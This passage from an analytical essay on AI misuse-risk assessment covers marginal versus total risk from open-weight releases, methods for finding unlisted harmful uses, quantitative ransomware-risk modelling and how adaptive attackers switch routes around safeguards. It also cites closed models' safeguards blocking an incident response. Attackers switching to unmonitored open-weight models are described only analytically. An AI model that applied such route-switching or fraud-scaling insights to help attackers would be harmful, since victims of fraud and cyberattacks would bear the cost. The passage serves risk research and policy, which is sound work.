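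An open-weight model released three months after a closed model of equal ability can still add a lot of risk, because it comes without the closed model's filters, monitoring and risk of losing an account. Wallace and colleagues assumed that attackers could already get as much help from o3 as from a version without refusals. That assumption sets a high baseline, which makes the extra risk from an open release look smaller.

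Price matters too. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### Five small steps

Supporters of open release often appeal to marginal risk, a concept for which Zhang cites Kapoor and colleagues (2024). They argue that if attackers can already download an equally good model, keeping another one private protects nobody and deprives honest users of something useful. OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss, and it is hard to fault for a single release.

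A limit on the risk each release may add does not limit total risk when developers release models one after another. Suppose the risk from open-weight models is 20 on an invented scale, and a developer may publish a model only if it adds no more than 3 points. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds 2 points, every release is allowed, but the total rises to 30.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
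|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 24 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 26 | 28 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 28 | 30 | 2 | 10 |

Every release passes, and the total rises by 10 points, more than three times the limit for a single release. Because each release raises the baseline for the next, a limit on the increase per release doesn't limit the total increase. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this, and want developers to consider absolute risk so that a series of open releases doesn't gradually raise it to a high or critical level.

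Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some scores in the gpt-oss study were uncertain by several percentage points, so a developer whose model added 2 points might honestly report no detectable increase.

A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. If the 3-point limit applied to the last column, the second release would fail. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds work roughly like this, because they compare a new model with the tools of 2023 or 2021 rather than last month's.

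But a fixed baseline can also lead to bad decisions. If a sixth developer built a model no better than the fifth's, the model would fail the test by a wide margin, yet blocking it would barely reduce the risk because the other five models are already public. Assessors therefore need to report the total risk as well as the marginal risk, so that governments and companies can see whether they need a shared limit or stronger defences.

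### The case for open release

Openness helped defenders after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reports that the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards prevented American closed models from helping. Safeguards often can't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. A company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply for special access to a closed model, but it can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

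Researchers benefit for the same reason. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. When Kimi K3 was available only through a hosted service, the two institutes could run only a selection of tests. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights. A hospital or government office can run its own copy without sending data to another company, and nobody else can alter or withdraw the model it depends on.

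According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If a few companies control the best AI, they also decide who may use it and on what terms. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

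Those examples are persuasive, but they don't depend on a model that can attack a company's network. Developers could publish thousands of small, specialised models without publishing the most dangerous ones. Seger's argument is harder to answer this way, because the most capable models are the ones that would concentrate power.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make building safer open-weight models a national priority. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and Hedlin doesn't want the United States to leave the field to others. This could help the many businesses that want an open-weight model and don't intend to misuse it. It would do less about attackers, who can choose the least protected model available.

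Defenders may also be slower to use the same tool. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. In biology, the delay between finding a fix and getting it to everyone could be much longer, because nobody can send out a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

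Defenders can also get help without an open release. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything like Mythos Preview. But Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, and Seger worries about that kind of power.

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that a developer can't take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them. If it keeps a safe model closed for six months, the world loses six months of benefits, but the developer can still publish the weights afterwards. When the evidence is poor and the possible harm is very large, as with biological weapons, that difference is a good reason to wait.

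Irreversibility isn't a reason to delay releasing a model's weights forever, though. It matters less when equally capable models are already public, or when the worst plausible harm is small. Deploying a closed model isn't completely reversible either, since somebody can steal the weights, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo an attack that has already happened.

A developer that is unsure can run the model as a service first, watch how people use it, let outsiders test it, and publish the weights later. Z.ai did a short version of this with two weeks of testing, about half the minimum the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations.

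## How can assessors find harmful uses that nobody has listed?

Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, and they presumably spent most of that time testing its hacking ability, since that is their specialty. If the model had also been unusually good at imitating a particular person's writing, a fraud investigator would have been more likely to notice than a security specialist.

No list of dangerous uses is complete, partly because one skill serves many purposes. A model that translates well helps tourists and hospitals, but it also helps a fraudster who wants victims in another country. Other companies build the model into products that its developer never sees, and users combine it with other tools. If 20 tools work with a model, a user can choose 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives the example of an AI system with a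 synthetic voice and access to aviation radio. Unless somebody asks whether such a system could intrude on pilots' channels, nobody will test for the abilities it would need or check whether pilots would believe it.

### Intended, foreseeable and unforeseen uses

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definitions of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any other use that could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

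This definition covers mistakes as well as malice, so somebody who asks a shop's chatbot for medical advice may be misusing it in the Act's sense without meaning any harm. The definition is partly circular, because it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. It also doesn't specify how hard people must try to foresee misuse or who has to do it, which matters because a fraud investigator will foresee things that a programmer won't.

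General-purpose models fit these definitions awkwardly, because both refer to AI systems with a stated purpose, while the Act defines a general-purpose model by its wide range of tasks. For the coding-and-biology model, repairing software is clearly an intended use and breaking into a company's network a foreseeable misuse. Article 3 has no term for a third group, unforeseen uses, which no assessor thought of before release. A use can leave this group quickly, because every later developer can foresee a criminal's new trick once it becomes public.

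The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* at least requires developers who sign it to tell the regulator what they assumed about how people would use the model and build it into products. They also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A regulator who knows of a use that contradicts those assumptions can then point it out.

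### Ways to extend the list

Goldstein and Sastry suggest several ways to start a list, such as asking experts in different fields, working through published catalogues of risks and checking what worries policymakers. These methods take little effort, but they mostly collect ideas that somebody has already had.

Writing scenarios can reveal a harmful use before any model is capable of it, including one that combines several tools. The Code requires scenarios for each risk that a developer identifies. A writer can start from an ability, such as imitating a person's writing, and ask who would pay for it and what else they would need, or start from a harm, such as a run on a bank, and ask what could cause it. Scenarios can't show that a use would work or that anybody would want it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Dark Speculation* that writers may favour dramatic events,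 harms that resemble past ones, and subjects they know well.

Open-ended testing produces better evidence because testers see what the model actually does. The developer lets them explore instead of giving them a fixed set of tasks. The Code requires some such testing to find unexpected behaviour, and METR's sample safety framework covers it in a separate part, with a section on what to do with the findings.

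Outsiders are particularly useful for this work. According to Goldstein and Sastry, employees may share the same assumptions, and if they believe the company wants to release a product, they have a reason not to test for new kinds of harm. But outsiders may have to sign confidentiality agreements that discourage them from speaking publicly. The Code also requires independent evaluators, although the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that a developer can do without them if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if the developer can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

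The testers needn't all be experts. The Code suggests interviewing ordinary people, including members of vulnerable groups, to gather information. A woman whose father lost his savings to a caller he trusted may describe a use that security specialists have missed.

Open-ended testing is limited by what the testers can imagine, so it means little if they find nothing new. Assessors could roughly estimate how many uses are missing by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 harmful uses and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's uses, so it may have found about half of all harmful uses. That suggests a total of about 30, and since the teams found 25 between them, about 5 are missing. The estimate assumes that all uses are equally easy to find and that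 the teams think independently. If both teams consist of hackers, their shared training will make their lists overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low.

Earlier models are the best guide to repeated misuse, and earlier technologies can help too. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and already on sale. A developer could compare a planned product with that description before anyone misuses it. Broekaert and Clarke also argue that adoption often begins with failed experiments, which groups then refine until something works. Clumsy misuse of an old model may therefore be an early warning. But assessors can't use past cases to find a use that depends on an ability no earlier model had.

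Monitoring is the only one of these methods that can find a use nobody has imagined, but only after somebody has started it. A developer that runs its own service can look for groups of similar requests that match no known type of misuse. The Code also suggests searching public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use, which can work for open-weight models too. But many harmful requests look ordinary on their own. For example, a polite message asking a customer to update their payment details could come from a real company, and the developer usually can't see who receives it. Closer monitoring would find more harmful uses, but it would also reduce everyone's privacy.

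### The PPOu framework, applied to personalised fraud

When somebody thinks of a new harmful use, assessors have to decide how seriously to take it. Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Sastry, who worked at OpenAI, propose three stages called plausibility, performance and observed use (PPOu). Assessors ask whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it can do it, and whether people use it that way in practice.

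Suppose X is a new general-purpose model and Y is personalised fraud, in which criminals use details about somebody's life to trick them into sending money.

At the plausibility stage, testers decide what would count as success and then try to get the model to achieve it once. They might give it details about a consenting volunteer and ask for a message that the volunteer would believe. One convincing message is enough, and a near miss may be too, since better prompts or further training could make the model succeed. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin for this reason. This stage is quick and can happen before release. But a model that produces one good message in 50 attempts would meet this standard, even though a criminal might find it useless.

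The performance stage measures quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and compares the model with the criminal's other options. Researchers can't defraud real people, but they can work with a company that already trains its staff by sending them fake scam emails. In a similar experiment on political lobbying, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, who replied to AI-written letters only a few per cent less often than to letters written by people.

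The amount of work a model can do can matter more than the quality of that work. In an invented example, a fraudster working alone writes 20 personal messages a day and 2% of them succeed, for an average of 0.4 victims a day. With a model, the fraudster sends 2,000 messages a day and only 0.5% succeed, but that averages 10 victims a day, 25 times as many. Testers who compared only how persuasive the messages were would conclude that the model was worse than writing by hand. The calculation also has to include other limits, because the fraudster may not have time to answer everyone who replies, or enough bank accounts to receive the money.

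In the third stage, assessors study what people do with the model after release. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what it is used for, by whom and how often. Assessors who expected criminals to use the model for the first message may discover that they mostly use it to keep up weeks of friendly conversation. They may also find an organised business with hundreds of staff where they expected individuals. Each discovery would change the defence. For instance, a developer needs to look at an account's whole history to catch a long deception, because no single message reveals it. The assessors can then return to the first stage with long conversations as a new Y.

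Observed use is direct evidence, but it overrepresents people who get caught, as do the records of past attacks that many threat profiles are based on. Collecting more cases of the same kind could even make the picture more misleading. Criminals who ignored one model may also adopt the next.

The framework's main limitation is that it reduces uncertainty only about uses someone has included. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge this and mostly leave it to others to think of new uses.

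### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard want to make the search for unlisted harmful uses routine. They worry that people treat the worst event on record as the worst that could happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Their remedy, "dark speculation", divides the work between people who imagine catastrophes and people who quantify them.

First, an agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe. The agency could be part of a government, a nonprofit or an insurance firm. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also keep updating their estimates for catastrophes that have already happened. The agency combines both sets of estimates into a total for decision-makers, publishes the story and the numbers, and writes the next story.

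A suitable story might begin with criminals who use cloned voices to phone thousands of customers of a medium-sized bank and tell them the bank is about to fail. The customers rush to withdraw their money, and by the next afternoon two other banks are in trouble. The details help the underwriters estimate the loss. A good story also contains at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. Here the bank might have given its customers a reliable way to check whether a call was genuine, so the exercise would also suggest a defence.

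The US government's terrorism insurance programme is a partial precedent. It has asked insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material in Atlanta, which has never happened. But the programme mainly asked for losses, so it provides much less support for the half of the proposal that involves estimating the probability of something new, which is harder.

The mathematical model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that occur at random. Each type of catastrophe has an average rate per year, λ, and an average loss, ξ, so its expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three groups: those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". The total risk is the sum of all three, but the agency can estimate only the first two. Each new story moves one catastrophe from the unknown group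 to the imagined group.

With invented numbers, an estimate after two stories might look like this:

| Catastrophe | Group | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage after a cyberattack | Observed | 0.5 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Bank run caused by cloned voices | Imagined | 0.005 | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Collapse of a national payment system | Imagined | 0.001 | $400 billion | $400 million |

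The total is $600 million a year, while an analyst who relied only on history would estimate $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow that such an analyst might still notice a share π of the imagined risk, in which case the estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each imagined catastrophe. With π at 25%, the estimate would be $225 million.

The analyst would also underestimate how much losses can vary from year to year. Losses from the payment system's collapse average $400 million a year, but they are zero in nearly every year and $400 billion in about one year in a thousand. An insurer that had set aside only the average would go bankrupt in the year of the collapse.

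Carpenter and colleagues keep the story writers and underwriters separate because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. Underwriters who didn't write the story can read it sceptically and give it a probability close to zero, so the process can reduce fears as well as raise them, and a story about the end of the world needn't lead straight to a ban. The separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer or better informed than the writers, because underwriters who are just as frightened will also set the probabilities too high.

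Another problem with the proposal is that nobody can check an estimated loss against an event that hasn't happened. The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, although one successful attack often inspires others. Attackers might learn from the published stories. A long list of imagined disasters could also make decision-makers overconfident that few unknown ones remain. Carpenter and colleagues offer a theory rather than trial results, and suggest that the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

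### Uses that came as a surprise

It is hard to prove that a use surprised a developer, because developers rarely publish everything they expected. One of the clearest cases, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, is a 2022 case involving a specialised model for discovering medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company that had built the model to speak at a conference about possible misuse. While preparing the talk, the company's scientists checked whether the model could also propose poisons, and found that it could. They later wrote that they had never thought of this before. Nobody had misused the model, and the scientists found the danger because of the laboratory's invitation.

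Governments have made similar mistakes. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US analysts feared that the Soviet Union would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide their activities. The analysts were right about which technology would be misused but wrong about who would misuse it and why.

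A more recent example comes from supporters of the Islamic State, one of whom circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader after the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Other supporters argued about whether their religion allowed this, and in later videos they blurred the newsreader's face. Broekaert and Clarke tracked this by studying the group's online networks. The companies that made the video tools may well have expected propaganda, but they are less likely to have expected a religious dispute to change how it looked, and a laboratory test would be very unlikely to reveal this.

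### Are developers worried about the wrong harms?

Some critics think assessors' main failing is that they do too little about well-known harms. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, that AI developers have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction while terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. Police called a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Brobst wants developers to take conventional attacks about as seriously as those with weapons of mass destruction, and to consider how probable a threat is as well as how large.

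Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. This is plausible, but the attacks differed in other ways too, and the Oklahoma City attackers got some of their knowledge from military training. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* is more cautious. It says that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, and that AI can't remove those obstacles. CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent.

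CSIS agrees that a focus on spectacular attacks is misleading. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, because terrorists generally prefer methods they know will work. CSIS expects AI to matter most in less dramatic activities, such as propaganda, recruitment and fraud to raise money.

Developers give these harms some attention. For example, they ban fraud, and their threat-intelligence reports describe accounts they have closed for it. But the rules push them towards a short list. The EU's Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, which would cover some propaganda. Conventional attacks and ordinary fraud get a full assessment only if the developer's own search identifies them as risks on the same scale.

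The usual reply is that testers and experts are scarce, so they should work on the worst outcomes first. Whether that is right depends on how much more likely AI makes those outcomes. Suppose AI adds 50 deaths a year from conventional attacks and also makes an attack that kills a million people slightly more likely. If it adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of the larger attack, the expected increase is 10 deaths a year, and conventional attacks deserve more attention. If it adds 1 in 10,000, the expected increase is 100 deaths a year, and the larger attack deserves more. Experts could easily disagree by that factor of ten, so the arithmetic alone can't settle which to work on first.

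A better argument for putting catastrophes first is that societies may not recover from one well enough to use its lessons, whereas they can learn from frequent harms, as banks do when they see a new kind of fraud. CSIS, despite its doubts about spectacular attacks, concludes that small probabilities of catastrophe "justify sustained vigilance". Broekaert and Clarke find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as propaganda and attack planning. They add that small improvements can compound into large effects. Dark speculation would be a poor way to notice this compounding, because its model excludes gradual changes by design.

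The two sides mostly want different kinds of work, so a developer can partly satisfy both. Tests that could stop a release should concentrate on catastrophes, because monitoring may detect one too late. Fraud, propaganda and conventional attacks happen often enough for a developer to count cases, notice changes and adjust its safeguards after release, at least while it controls the model.

Brobst's proposals could also affect people who mean no harm. He wants stronger safeguards against translating weapons manuals, which would also hinder soldiers, journalists and museum staff. He also wants developers to help police and intelligence agencies identify accounts used for illegal activities, even when the users' conversations with the model don't immediately break its terms of use. That might prevent an attack, but investigators would also read the conversations of people who turned out to be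 innocent.

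## Can the risk be put in numbers when attackers adapt?

A developer deciding whether to search more of its users' conversations would want to know how much harm the search might prevent. Capability tests can't provide that estimate because they produce scores, not numbers of victims or dollars lost. In December 2025, a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI proposed a way to estimate harm from such scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

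For each kind, they estimate the harm in an average year by multiplying four numbers:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

AI could raise any of the four factors by persuading more people to try, letting each of them try more often, helping more attempts succeed, or making each success more damaging.

### An estimate without AI

The team first listed attackers, targets and types of attack, which could be combined into 560 scenarios. From these, cybersecurity experts helped it pick nine that were realistic, common in the past and likely to get easier with AI. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments (OC1 on RAND's scale) to a state espionage operation (OC5). The team measures all harm in dollars, so deaths from an attack on a power grid don't count separately.

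It then estimated a baseline for each scenario, meaning the harm to expect if attackers got no significant help from AI. In the scenario it studied most closely, a gang of about ten professionals breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees, copies its files, locks the originals and demands a ransom. The baseline is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each of these figures rests on further estimates. Murray and colleagues got 10 gangs by starting with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked businesses this big, that 40% of those both copied and locked files, and that 29% of those broke in as the scenario describes. With other plausible shares, they got 1 gang or 40.

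The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack, because the gang has to complete them all. The team took the steps from the ATT&CK catalogue. Ten steps that each succeed 76% of the time, for example, would give about the same figure (0.76¹⁰).

The team compared its result with an estimate of total ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these ten gangs, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The estimate for 2024 is $813 million. This is a useful check on the ransoms, but it doesn't test the cost of recovering from the attacks, which makes up about four-fifths of the harm in the baseline.

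An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, the team falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the set to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the falsified numbers may have been easier to spot than honest errors.

### From test scores to harm

Next the team had to estimate how AI changes each number. It asked experts to suppose that the gang had full access to an AI model, and that a particular test task was the hardest one the model could reliably solve. It then asked them how likely the gang would be to complete a given step and how many gangs would try.

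The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (the hacking challenges mentioned earlier) and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Some of the matches were poor. The team used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could lock files, but admitted that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

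The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and estimated everything again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

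Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate however hard the task was. Experts who disagreed with the group should arguably have been less certain, but many didn't give wider ranges.

This process can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team used human experts for only one scenario. For the other eight, it gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five fictional professional profiles and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

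Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with the human experts on the small-business ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was more accurate, but if the human experts were, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

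The team combined the answers using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The benchmark score affects the four main numbers, and the chance of completing each step assumes that the attacker has completed the one before. The team then ran 100,000 simulations. Each one picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. This technique, called Monte Carlo sampling, shows how often each result comes up.

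Simulation gives a much more sensible range than multiplying the high estimates for all four factors together. If the factors were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding its high estimate, all four would exceed theirs in only 1 simulation in 160,000.

### How much harm does AI add?

AI models from late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for the amateur invoice fraudster, because AI can write personal emails and collect information about targets. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

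The team also calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to each increase. If AI doubled the number of gangs and quadrupled their chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, which is three doublings. The number of gangs would account for one of the three doublings and the chance of success for the other two. No single factor contributed the most across the nine scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think that part of the reduction came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team's formula for the average is:

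average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40. The average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10. The expected harm drops by about a quarter, although the expert's best guess hasn't changed.

The ranges are very wide even for a single scenario. The table shows the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small businesses, with the AI of late 2025. The true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

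| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15.1% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total harm per year | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | about 200 |

The chance of success has the widest range here, probably because it combines uncertain estimates for many steps. But across all nine scenarios, the team found that knowing any one factor would still leave much of the total uncertain, and concluded that all four factors contribute to the uncertainty to a similar extent. Better capability tests alone would therefore not make the estimate precise, because they don't measure how many gangs there are.

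Even a range this wide leaves things out. The human experts thought extreme losses were more likely than the simulated experts did, especially for more capable AI. The team also asked for uncertainty about the average, which poorly captures a rare attack that costs a thousand times as much as a typical one. The team recommends modelling such attacks separately and says the method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack.

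The estimates have also aged quickly. In late 2025 the best Cybench result the team used was 55%, but within a few months Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the benchmark with repeated attempts. The team's estimates for an AI that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks may now be more relevant. For the same scenario, these range from $30 million to $2.9 billion a year, with a most likely value of $196 million, about twice the late-2025 figure. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on any of these exact numbers and consider comparisons between scenarios and factors more useful.

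### Should experts estimate the parts or the whole?

When the team presented its work on an online forum, one commenter suggested it would be more accurate to show experts an AI model, describe everything it can do, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. An expert answering that question can consider factors the four numbers leave out. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, companies that lose a lot of money improve their defences, and the easiest victims may already have been robbed. A government might also step in if losses grew fast enough.

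The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. When they answer a broad one, each may imagine a different attack, so it's hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or just interpret the question differently. Research from the 1980s and 1990s found that people estimate better when they break a problem into parts, though the team acknowledged that this might not apply to its own models. The team also argued that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. A company that wants to reduce the risk needs to know whether AI is bringing in new gangs or helping existing ones get past a particular defence.

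The commenter wasn't persuaded by the argument that experts agree more about narrow questions. If they agree about every part but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organisers chose how to combine the parts, so the method may hide the most important disagreement instead of resolving it.

I think the commenter is right about that, and Murray and colleagues admit some of the same problems in their methodology paper. They write that splitting a risk into parts forces them to specify how an attack happens, which inevitably leaves out some real possibilities. They also don't link the number of actors to the chance of success, although they would expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to succeed. A model that treats the two separately could miss the harm from the extra attackers, as in the earlier example of 20 groups that became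 40.

But asking experts for the total doesn't guarantee that they will consider any of this. They may forget about defenders, or consider them and get the effect wrong, and a reader can't tell from a single number. The team would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers, but hasn't had the time or the money to pay the experts. A large gap between the two totals would at least show that either the experts' estimate or the model was missing something.

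### When attackers respond to defences

Terrorism researchers had a similar argument more than a decade earlier. After the attacks of September 11, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked threats with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance it succeeds. SaferAI's formula has the same structure, except that it splits threat into actors and attempts.

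Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, pointed out that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. For example, suppose half of a city's banks have good security. Criminals attack each of these banks once a year and succeed 10% of the time. They attack each of the others nine times a year and succeed 50% of the time. The average bank faces 5 attacks a year, and the average chance of success is 30%. Multiplying these gives 1.5 successful attacks per bank a year, but the true average is 2.3 because criminals attack the weaker banks more often.

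Unlike earthquakes, attackers choose what to do after looking at the defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give the example of a government that ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the government has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, and so chooses the third. The ranking might have been right before the attacker saw it, but it is now wrong because the attacker used it to choose.

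Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem if attackers can do their own research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against B, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker simply picks the attack more likely to succeed, the defender should concentrate on B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both.

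But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting against both now saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). What the attacker might learn therefore changes which defence is better, even though the defender's estimates for A and B stay the same.

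Past data can mislead for the same reason. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has records of more than 2,000 attacks but doesn't know which ones the enemy's best people carried out:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

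B works better than A for both groups. The defender sees only the last row and concludes that A is the bigger weakness, but A looks more dangerous there only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

Critics replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. The critics also objected that the examples were too simple. Brown and Cox responded, correctly, that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. However, a counterexample doesn't show how large the errors are in practice.

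The errors are probably smaller for common crimes, because analysts can update their figures when criminals change tactics. For instance, the ransomware group Clop used to both steal and lock its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A group planning a biological attack may act only once, which would give analysts no chance to update their figures.

### Two routes

The same difficulty arises when a developer estimates how much a new safeguard will help. Suppose attackers can take either of two routes. Route A succeeds 30% of the time and route B 20%. An analyst who has studied past attacks assumes that attackers choose A 80% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of 28% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20%).

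A new safeguard cuts the success rate of route A from 30% to 5%. If attackers keep choosing A 80% of the time, the overall rate falls from 28% to 8% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%), so the safeguard seems to stop more than two-thirds of successful attacks. But an attacker who always takes the best route would switch to B and succeed 20% of the time, so the safeguard stops only a third of that attacker's successes.

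Route A might be the developer's own online service, while route B is an open-weight model. After the developer improves its filters, it sees much less misuse on its service and may conclude that the filters have worked. It can't see the attackers who have moved to the open-weight model.

This is a problem for Murray and colleagues because one of their main reasons for quantifying risk is to help defenders decide what to protect first, and their models assume that defences stay the same. They say they could extend the models to include defenders' reactions, which they left out partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their analysis of individual steps can still be useful if the defender strengthens a step that every route includes, such as collecting the money in attacks made for profit.

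### Planning for an attacker who chooses

Suppose that for the same price the developer could instead reduce both routes to 15%. Which option is better depends on how the attackers behave:

| Defence | Success if attackers choose A 80% of the time | Success if attackers take the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% |
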